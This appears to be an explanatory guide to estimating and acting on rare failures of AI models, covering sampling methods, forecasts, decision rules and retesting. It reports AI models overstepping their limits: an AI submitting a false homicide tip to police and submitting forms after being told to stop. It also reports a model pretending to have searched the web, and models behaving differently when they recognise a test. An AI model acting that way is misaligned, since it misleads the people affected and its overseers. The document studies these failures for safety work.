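About 90% of the time, the 500 samples contain no stories, and the estimate is about 0.004%, less than half the true rate. The standard error also looks small, because all the weights are equal. In nearly all the remaining cases, one story appears and adds 0.3 ÷ 500, or 0.06 percentage points, which makes the estimate more than six times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate, but hardly any are close to it. If the proposal never produced stories, the estimate would stay near 0.004% no matter how many samples the tester took.

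Making the proposal fail more often doesn't necessarily help, because it also moves the proposal further from the original model. Long outputs make the mismatch worse, since an output's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the original model gives each token a probability only 1% higher than the proposal does, a 500-token output has a weight of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained proposals to make the rare event more common while keeping the weights stable. For one family of test events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct counting, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about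 16 of the true probability. That is enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not from 1 in 10 million. They tested only two small models, on events whose probability they could check independently.

In importance sampling, each failure adds its weight divided by *n* to the estimate. The method assumes the proposal adequately covers every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate. A tester can partly check this by taking an isolated failure from ordinary testing and calculating the probability of its text under both models. If the resulting weight is far above those of the failures the proposal produced, the proposal is probably missing that kind of failure.

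### A small change of wording

Even an exact failure rate for one input may be a poor guide to the rates for similar inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated failure rate of Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

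Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings made harmful answers more likely. For each of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated rate. With the rewording, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

### Forecasting the worst input

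In February 2025, Jones and colleagues introduced a way to forecast the highest per-input failure rate among many inputs from a test of far fewer. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The tester first estimates the failure rate *p* of every input in the test, including those that have never failed, and converts each rate to a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

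The score rises with the failure rate. For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high:

ln(share of inputs) = *a* × score + *b*

The tester fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of 100,000 inputs, the tester extends the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, reads off the score and converts it back to a failure rate.

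Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs the highest failure rate is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. For simplicity, this example fits the line through only these two points. From the top 1 in 100 inputs to the top 1 in 1,000, the exponent (ignoring the minus sign) shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. On a straight line, every further tenfold step shrinks it by the same factor, so for 1 in 100,000 it is 4 × ⅔ × ⅔, or about 1.78. The worst of 100,000 inputs is therefore forecast to fail at a rate of 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. That is about once in 60 runs, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst input in the test.

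The forecast is sensitive to the few inputs with the highest rates. If the highest rate in the test had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the same calculation would give about 1 in 3,000, which is 50 times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of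 the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in place of the full failure rate, because calculating that probability requires no sampling. This measure leaves out every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its runs.

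To use a single observed failure in this forecast, the tester first has to find the failure rate of the input that produced it. If that rate is high enough, it supplies one of the ten points. The input must also be a random draw from the population, so one that a red team found by searching can't be used. The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last measured point and that future inputs come from the same population. The researchers never tested it on more than 1,000 times as many inputs as they had measured.

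### From a fitted line to measured rates

In 2026 Angell and colleagues took up the same question, but replaced the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the full failure rate. They also predicted the results for new inputs directly from the measured rates, without fitting a line. If *F* is the share of test inputs with a failure rate at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new inputs exceeds it is

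1 − *F*ⁿ

For example, if 1 in 2,000 test inputs is above the threshold, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 5,000 new inputs will be too.

The researchers tried this on 7,725 rewordings, using 30% of them to predict the rest, and the predictions were close. But the split appears to have been by rewording. If so, nearly every request had versions in both parts, and the test shows only that the method can predict rates for new wordings of known requests, which is easier than predicting them for new requests. The method also can't forecast a rate higher than any it has measured. If no test input exceeds the threshold, *F* is 1 and the predicted chance is zero however large *n* is. Jones's line can go beyond the measured rates, but this relies on the assumption about its shape.

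### Replaying past conversations

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, estimates average failure rates over ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They cut off each conversation after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model scores the replies in 20 categories of misbehavior, such as hate, sexual content and lying about tool use. The share of replies in each category is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave that way in use.

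Random sampling includes each kind of conversation at roughly its natural frequency, so the tester doesn't have to weight scenarios separately. Replayed conversations are also harder to recognize as tests. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behavior, it labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. A model that changes its behavior when it recognizes a test is therefore less likely to distort the forecast.

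The sample leaves out business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. Each replay also covers only one reply.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. In a separate experiment on coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a model simulated the tools' responses with access to the original session, a copy of the code and other aids. A second model mistook the resulting sessions for the real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

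### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use. Their main analysis uses the April forecasts, which they registered before anyone on the team began looking at the real rates on April 21.

Most forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The least accurate GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Differences between the replay software and the real system appear to have caused most of the large errors. Without those differences,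 the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Deployment Simulation did about as well overall as simply assuming that every rate stays the same as for the previous model, although the researchers had predicted it would do better. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Its value therefore lies in detecting changes, although a developer can't know in advance which categories will change. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes of at least that size in disallowed content, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts.

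The real rates also changed while the same model was in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week for one model than it did between successive models, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A failure can therefore persist for months without a constant rate, and a forecast made from one month's conversations may be wrong for the next.

### How rare a failure a replay can find

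One failure in a replay of 100,000 conversations gives an observed rate of 0.001%, with an exact interval from 0.000025% to 0.0056%. OpenAI's forecasts add half a failure to each count, which is almost the same as using the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior from earlier. The forecast is therefore 0.5 per 100,000 with no failures and 1.5 with one. The method assumes that the old conversations resemble future ones and that the replay reproduces the conditions of real use.

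Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 real conversations after the release, and found none. They assumed that their search would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurred in 0.00286% of conversations would appear 20 times on average, and would appear fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing any at or above that rate was at most 5%. If the search was as sensitive as they assumed, the result rules out new kinds of misbehavior more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

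The method can't reliably detect much rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for it afterward, which would apply importance sampling to inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes the same limitation. It estimates how often ten models with downloadable weights and two leading commercial models use extreme amounts of computing resources.

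### A test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private records, so the company also tested its method on WildChat, a public set of conversations that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues found that the method's estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

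Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe this test in more detail in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and include two more models. They replayed about 100,000 conversations for each model, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. That rate is close to the 0.00286% in the search of real conversations, but that search required at least ten cases in a sample seven times as large.

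Estimates based on WildChat were poor for failures that mostly affect agents. In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain few situations in which an agent could fail. An outside tester can use WildChat to roughly estimate a chatbot's failure rate, but it is unreliable for an agent's.

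### Weighted ensemble sampling

Importance sampling needs a second model, and a poor choice of that model can ruin the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid the second model by changing how they allocate their samples. Their method comes from molecular simulation.

Suppose a tester starts 100 outputs from the same input, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after a few tokens. Two look as if they might become harmful, and the other 98 look safe. The tester draws 50 copies from the first group and keeps 50 outputs from the second. Each group's total weight stays the same, so each copy in the first group now has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.0004, and each output in the second has 0.98 ÷ 50 = 0.0196. The original model then continues all 100, and the copies diverge because it draws new random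 tokens for each. After several rounds, the tester estimates the failure rate by adding up the weights of the outputs that failed. If only five outputs failed after a single round, all from the first group, the estimate would be 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

The estimate is right on average however the tester groups the outputs, because copying and removing outputs never changes a group's total weight. A poor grouping can still make individual estimates very inaccurate. Each failure adds its own weight to the estimate, so if one of the outputs that looked safe fails, it adds 0.0196, almost ten times as much as the five other failures combined. Copies also share their opening words, so five failures from one ancestor are weaker evidence than five independent ones. A useful estimate depends on the assumption that unfinished outputs show early signs of failure.

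Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000. When they grouped unfinished outputs by the model's internal activity at first and by the judge's score later, the best version was 2.16 times as efficient as direct counting. Grouping with a poor guide was less efficient than direct counting, at 0.38 times its efficiency with the judge's score alone and 0.18 times with random groups.

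The importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues also did worse than direct counting on this task. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0037 percentage points over repeated runs, while direct counting with the same number of samples would have had about 0.0029. This is far from a saving of 10 to 20 times, though a proposal more suited to the task might have done better. The two methods can't be ranked by how close their average estimates came to the true rate, because the reference rate came from only about 13 failures in a million samples. The exact interval for that rate, 0.00066% to 0.0021%, includes both averages.

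On Llama 3.1 8B, some of the failures were common enough to count directly. For a disinformation request that produced failures in 2.6% of runs, the weighted ensemble's estimates varied by 0.52 percentage points. Direct counting with the same 1,024 samples would have had a standard error of 0.50 percentage points.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as harmful, which raised the true rate from 0.0044% to 0.029%. They then estimated the new rate from the outputs they already had. The weighted ensemble's estimates were within 15% of the true rate, and the better versions were within about 2%. The importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low because the proposal had concentrated on the original kind of failure. A developer who expects to revise its scoring rule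 may therefore prefer the weighted ensemble, if it has the model access that the better versions require.

### Scoring estimates of rare events

Researchers who compare these methods must choose how to score errors. If the true rate is one in a million and the estimate is zero, the absolute error is only one in a million, even though the estimate missed the problem entirely. Scores based on the logarithm of the estimate instead give an estimate of zero an infinite penalty.

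In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that avoids both problems. For a true rate *q* and an estimate *r*, the penalty is

*q*^(*α* − 2) × ∫ (*t* − *q*) × (*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, with *t* running from *q* to *r*

The small number *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same at every failure rate. The number *α* sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gets about the same penalty, and a larger *α* penalizes underestimates more.

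OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking, which was about 21 times too low, shows how much this choice matters. With *α* = 2 and a negligible *ε*, its penalty is 16.7, whereas a forecast 21 times too high would have a penalty of only 2.1. With *α* = 1.5, both penalties would be 5.5.

For their main comparison, Williams and colleagues used a score based on the probability of the observed counts under each forecast. This score gives the same relative error more weight in a common category than in a rare one. "Fabricated facts", with 322 cases per 100,000 replies, has about 70 times the weight of extremism, with 4.6. This weighting is reasonable if all failures are equally bad, but a developer who worries most about rare and severe failures needs a score that the common categories don't dominate.

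The choice of *α* can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Parulekar and Liu compared a method with little bias to one that tends to overestimate. At *α* = 1.5, the method with little bias did better on two of three models and tied on the third. At *α* = 2, the method that tends to overestimate did better. Researchers should therefore choose *α* before they see the results, based on how much worse it would be to miss a failure than to raise a false alarm.

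The tests covered only very small models, and a "failure" meant that a chosen token was the model's most probable next token after a string of random tokens. Every score assumes that the reference rate is correct. The reference rates came from about 4.3 billion samples, but an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that many samples. One more or one fewer occurrence would change the reference rate by about a quarter.

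## Decide what to do after one failure

A developer usually has to act before knowing the failure rate precisely. After one failure in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.025% to 5.4%, and narrowing it could take weeks. Whether to wait depends on how much harm each failure does and on the consequences of a delay. For some failures, the right decision is the same at every rate in that interval.

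### Compare the expected harm with the cost of acting

The expected harm over a period is

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

The average harm per failure allows for failures that come to nothing. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a disaster costing $1 billion, the average is $1 million. Stopping the system is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping, which happens above a break-even rate:

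break-even rate = cost of stopping ÷ (number of uses × average harm per failure)

Suppose a service handles a million requests a week, and a one-week pause would cost its developer and users $200,000. A random test has found one failure in 100 trials.

| Average harm per failure | Break-even rate | Position relative to the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (a wrong unit conversion) | 200% | Above it |
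| $50 (a wrong payment that staff must reverse) | 0.4% | Inside it |
| $1 million (a small chance of a disaster) | 1 in 5 million | Far below it |

The break-even rate for the unit conversions is above 100%, so a pause would cost more than the errors even if every request failed. The developer should fix the fault while the service runs. In the last row, even the lowest rate in the range would produce 250 failures a week and an expected harm of $250 million, so the developer should stop the service at once. More trials could change the decision only in the case of the wrong payments.

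A partial measure can also change the decision. If having staff approve every payment cost $20,000 a week, it would break even at a failure rate of 0.04%, so it would be worth doing at nearly every rate in the range.

The calculation depends on whose losses it includes. A developer loses money during a pause, while strangers may suffer most of the harm from a failure, so a developer that counts only its own losses will stop too rarely. A pause can also hurt people. If the system warns pharmacists about dangerous combinations of drugs, they will miss warnings about some patients while it is off.

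### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. It wrote the tip as someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

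The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on September 28. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, and that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

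The police needed to know about the model's false tip, whether the model does such things once in ten tasks or once in a million. The tip was already in their records and could send detectives after an innocent person, while a phone call to correct it takes almost no effort. The US government now applies the same reasoning. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that officials require AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents. One incident is enough to trigger this duty, just as one reading above a ceiling limit is enough to breach it.

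The failure rate matters for deciding later whether to let models act on live websites again. Outsiders can't calculate the failure rate because nobody has published the number of example tasks, but there were related cases. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after losing access to its practice copy.

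Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of all these cases as "minimal". That is a fair description of what happened, but in the Philadelphia case the outcome depended on a spam filter. A developer should judge severity by what could plausibly have followed. Anthropic's response was broader than the word "minimal" suggests, since it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behavior.

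Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, so faster monitoring would have helped far more than a faster decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that ends a task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier might not have caught the tip, because this test used live web pages by design.

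### Whether one severe failure should stop the system

The break-even rate gives a reason to stop after a single severe failure. When that rate is 1 in 5 million, a developer would need about 15 million trials without a failure to show that the system is below it, and people would keep using the system in the meantime. The developer can end a pause if the alarm proves false, but can't take back weapon instructions that someone has already copied. Anthropic took this approach on July 23, 2026, when it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day it began reviewing its transcripts, before it knew how many runs had reached real systems.

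The objection to such a rule is that it penalizes whoever tests most. Suppose two developers have identical models that fail in 1 of every 100,000 trials. One runs 1,000 trials and has a 1% chance of finding a failure. The other runs 100,000 and has a 63% chance. The rule is about 63 times as likely to stop the more careful developer, although the models are equally dangerous, and this gives both developers a reason to test less. The rule also penalizes searching old records, since a developer that never searches finds nothing to disclose. The fourth incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) came to light only because the company searched again.

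A careful developer that finds a severe failure is right to stop, and the mistake is to let a developer that has tested less continue. Regulators can correct this by requiring the same minimum number of trials from everyone and by giving a short clean record less weight than a long one. By the rule of three, even 1,000 clean trials only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Regulators can also keep the pause separate from any punishment, and fine developers for hiding or delaying a report instead of for finding a failure.

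This reply depends on outside checks, because a developer could meet the minimum with easy inputs. It is also much weaker when each failure does little harm. In that case, a rule that counts failures and ignores the number of trials stops careful developers for no good reason, and the regulator should limit the failure rate instead.

### Test until the evidence is strong enough

When the decision does depend on the rate, a tester wants to stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow for checking the results after every trial. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a method that does, the sequential probability ratio test.

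The tester first chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, here 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. After each trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio for the higher rate against the lower one, starting from 1:

- A pass multiplies the ratio by 0.99 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.991.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.001, or 10.

With 5% error rates, the tester rejects the system when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 19. Otherwise the tester continues testing.

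Without any failures, the number of passes needed to accept is

ln 19 ÷ −ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999) = 2.944 ÷ 0.00905 ≈ 325

Each failure adds ln 10 ÷ 0.00905, or about 254, to the number of passes required. A single failure is never enough to reject the system, because it raises the ratio to 10 at most. Two failures multiply the ratio by 100, which is enough to reject the system if they come early. The table rounds up to whole trials.

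| Failures so far | Reject if the latest one comes by trial | Otherwise accept after a total of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 326 passes |
| 1 | – | 580 passes |
| 2 | 185 | 835 passes |
| 3 | 440 | 1,089 passes |

If the first 100 trials of this test include one failure, the ratio is 4.1. The tester then needs 481 more passes to accept the system, and would reject it if a second failure occurred within the next 85 trials. But if the tester began the sequential test because of a failure, that failure should not count. The ratio should start at 1 with new inputs drawn at random.

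A fixed-length test needs 628 trials to keep both error rates within 5%, and it accepts a system with up to two failures. Wald's test needs about 410 trials on average if the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 250 if it is 1 in 100. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either failure rate.

A tester who accepts the system after 326 clean trials has good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but not much against 0.5%, because the ordinary 95% upper bound is still 0.9%. To choose between lower failure rates, such as 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, with the same error rates, the tester needs about 32,700 clean trials in a row.

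The method can also monitor results that keep arriving. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that the method could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, well before investigators did.

### A new fault or the same steady rate

After release, a developer may see a second failure and wonder whether something has changed. One simple check is to record the number of trials between each failure and the previous one, and plot these gaps in order. By the earlier formula for at least one failure, a system with a steady failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 4.9% chance of failing again within 500 trials. The table lists five invented gaps for a system with that recorded rate.

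| Trials since the previous failure | Chance of a gap this short at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 12,400 | 71% |
| 3,100 | 27% |
| 8,700 | 58% |
| 21,500 | 88% |
| 450 | 4.4% |

A steady rate often produces as much scatter as the first four gaps show, though they differ by a factor of seven. The fifth gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a new fault. About one gap in 20 will be shorter than about 500 by chance, so a chart of 20 gaps has a 64% chance of including at least one that short.

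If another failure occurs 600 trials later, the evidence is much stronger, because the chance that two particular gaps add up to 1,050 trials or fewer is 0.5%.

Checking for short gaps between failures also misses many real changes. If a fault raises the failure rate tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the next failure will come within 500 trials only 39% of the time. A gap that short is about eight times as likely with the fault as without it, but if such faults affect one release in 50, the probability of a fault after one short gap is only about 14%.

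Examining the failures often answers the question sooner. The developer should mark every change of model, system prompt or software on the chart, and compare the new failures with the old ones. Two failures of an unfamiliar kind just after an update suggest a new fault, while two familiar ones months after the last update are more likely to come from chance or a change in what users ask.

The chart should measure the gaps between failures in trials rather than days, because a steady failure rate per trial produces more failures per day as use grows. The chart also needs a baseline from a long record. If 1 in 10,000 is only the developer's estimate, an early second failure may mean the estimate was wrong from the start.

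### Retest after a fix

After a fix, the developer should rerun the failed input, but passing shows at most that this input was repaired. Twenty clean reruns are good evidence of a repair if the input used to fail in 30% of runs, but not if it used to fail in 1%. Even a successful repair may block only one wording and leave similar requests as dangerous as before.

For example, Search Engine Journal reports that when Anthropic tested its October safeguards on the cases it had reported, they blocked every one. This was worth checking, but Anthropic already knew about these cases when it ran the test. New cases that played no part in designing the safeguards would be better evidence.

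To find out whether the average failure rate has fallen, the developer needs to test new inputs from the same population. If the rate is still 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 trials will produce no failures, and it takes 299 trials to bring that chance below 5%.

Even 299 passes in a row may not show that the fix worked. After one failure in 100 trials, the original failure rate could have been 0.1%, and a system with that rate passes 299 trials in a row 74% of the time even without a fix.

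The developer can test the fix with far fewer trials by using inputs similar to the one that failed. Suppose the old model fails on 30% of new requests of this kind. If the fix did nothing, the chance of nine clean results in a row would be 0.7⁹, or about 4%. Nine clean results would then be enough to show an improvement on this kind of request, but not to show that the remaining failure rate is low. The developer should also repeat the earlier tests, because a change that removes one fault can introduce another.

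### Littlewood and Wright's rules for safety-critical software

Engineers faced the same question with a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The system was allowed to fail in at most 1 of 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that calls for a shutdown. A run of 4,603 simulated demands without a failure would show with 99% confidence that it met this requirement. If the system failed, the engineers would have to remove the fault, and the regulator would then have to decide how much more testing to require.

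One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the failure, although it seems strict because it gives no credit for earlier passes. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, instead count every demand since testing began. They start from a uniform prior on the failure rate, so the distribution after *j* failures in *N* demands is Beta(*j* + 1, *N* − *j* + 1). Testing ends when this distribution gives a 99% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That takes 4,602 demands if there are no failures, one fewer than the ordinary calculation requires, and 6,635 in total if there is one.

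After the first failure, the system must therefore pass 6,635 demands minus the number already run. That is 6,634 more if it fails on the first demand, 5,635 if it fails on demand 1,000, and 2,033 if it fails on demand 4,602, the last of the original test. Repeating the original test is too lenient if the failure comes in the first 2,032 demands, and stricter than this rule if it comes after demand 2,033.

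Littlewood and Wright prefer a second rule, which sets a target for future performance. Being 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher, and the first rule ignores how much higher. The second rule requires a high probability that the next *m* demands all pass. After *N* demands without a failure, this probability is

(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + *m* + 1)

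With *N* = 4,602 and *m* = 46, the probability is 99%, so both rules start with the same test. One failure among the *N* demands multiplies the probability by a second factor, *N* ÷ (*N* + *m*). To keep the probability at 99%, both factors have to be closer to 1, which takes about twice as many demands.

| Failures so far | Total demands, first rule | Total demands, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
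| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the second rule, a failure always makes the next test longer than the original one. Even if the system fails on demand 4,602, it has to pass another 4,627 demands.

The formula also shows that a clean record is weak evidence about the distant future. If *m* equals *N*, the probability is about one half, so a system that has just passed 4,602 demands has only about an even chance of passing all of the next 4,602.

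The order of testing also matters. The reactor's testers generated demands at random but ran them in batches by type of accident, much as AI testers often group tests by category of harm. They could not stop at the first failure, because it might not have come first in a random order, so they had to finish all 4,602 demands before applying the table to the total.

Both rules rest on several assumptions:

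- The demands are independent and resemble those of real operation.
- Testers can always tell whether the system responded correctly.
- Nothing is known about the failure rate beforehand.
- The failure rate stays the same throughout, so a fix neither improves the system nor makes it worse.

Littlewood and Wright defend giving no credit for a fix, because nobody knows how much of the failure rate came from the fault that was found. They concede that the rules are not cautious enough about a bad fix, which could raise the rate by any amount.

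That weakness is more serious for AI models. An engineer can often find the faulty lines in a conventional program and change only those, but retraining a model can alter its behavior on any input. After retraining, a developer shouldn't give earlier passes full credit. A cautious approach is to require the second rule's test, which is always longer than the original after a failure, and to count only trials of the new model. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this means at least 4,627 clean trials. For much lower limits, testing alone is impractical. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognizes this.

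### A sample report of one failure

This invented report concerns an agent that sends invoices by email. A reader can copy it and replace the entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | On November 12, 2026, the agent sent a test customer's invoice to another test customer with the same surname. No real customer was affected. |
| System | Invoice Agent 3.1, temperature 1, system prompt of November 10. The full input, output and action log are attached. |
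| How the team found it | The team drew 1,000 tasks at random from October's records and ran each once. It chose the number in advance. Task 412 failed, and the other 999 passed. |
| Scoring | A program compared every recipient with the customer record. A reviewer confirmed the failure. |
| Other tests in this round | Five tests of other harms, with 1,000 trials each and no failures. |
| Average failure rate | 0.1% observed, with an exact 95% interval of 0.0025% to 0.56%. |
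| Comparison with the limit | The limit is 1 in 1,000. A system exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 63% of such tests, so this result doesn't show whether the agent meets it. |
| Reruns of the failed input | 6 failures in 20, leaving out the original (95% interval 12% to 54%). |
| New inputs of the same kind | 9 failures in 50 new tasks with two customers who share a surname (95% interval 9% to 31%). |
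| Expected harm | 4 of the 1,000 random tasks were of this kind. At 200,000 tasks a month, that means about 800 such tasks and 140 misdirected invoices. The true number could be several times higher or lower. |
| Action | Since November 12, staff have approved every invoice when two customers share a surname. Other invoices continue as normal. |
| People informed | The data protection officer, on November 12. |
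| Retest after the fix | 299 new tasks with shared surnames, then 1,000 new random tasks. Staff approval ends only if none of the 299 fails, which would show with 95% confidence that the rate on such tasks is below 1%, or 8 invoices a month. |
| Still unknown | Whether someone could cause this failure deliberately, and whether other kinds of task have the same fault. |
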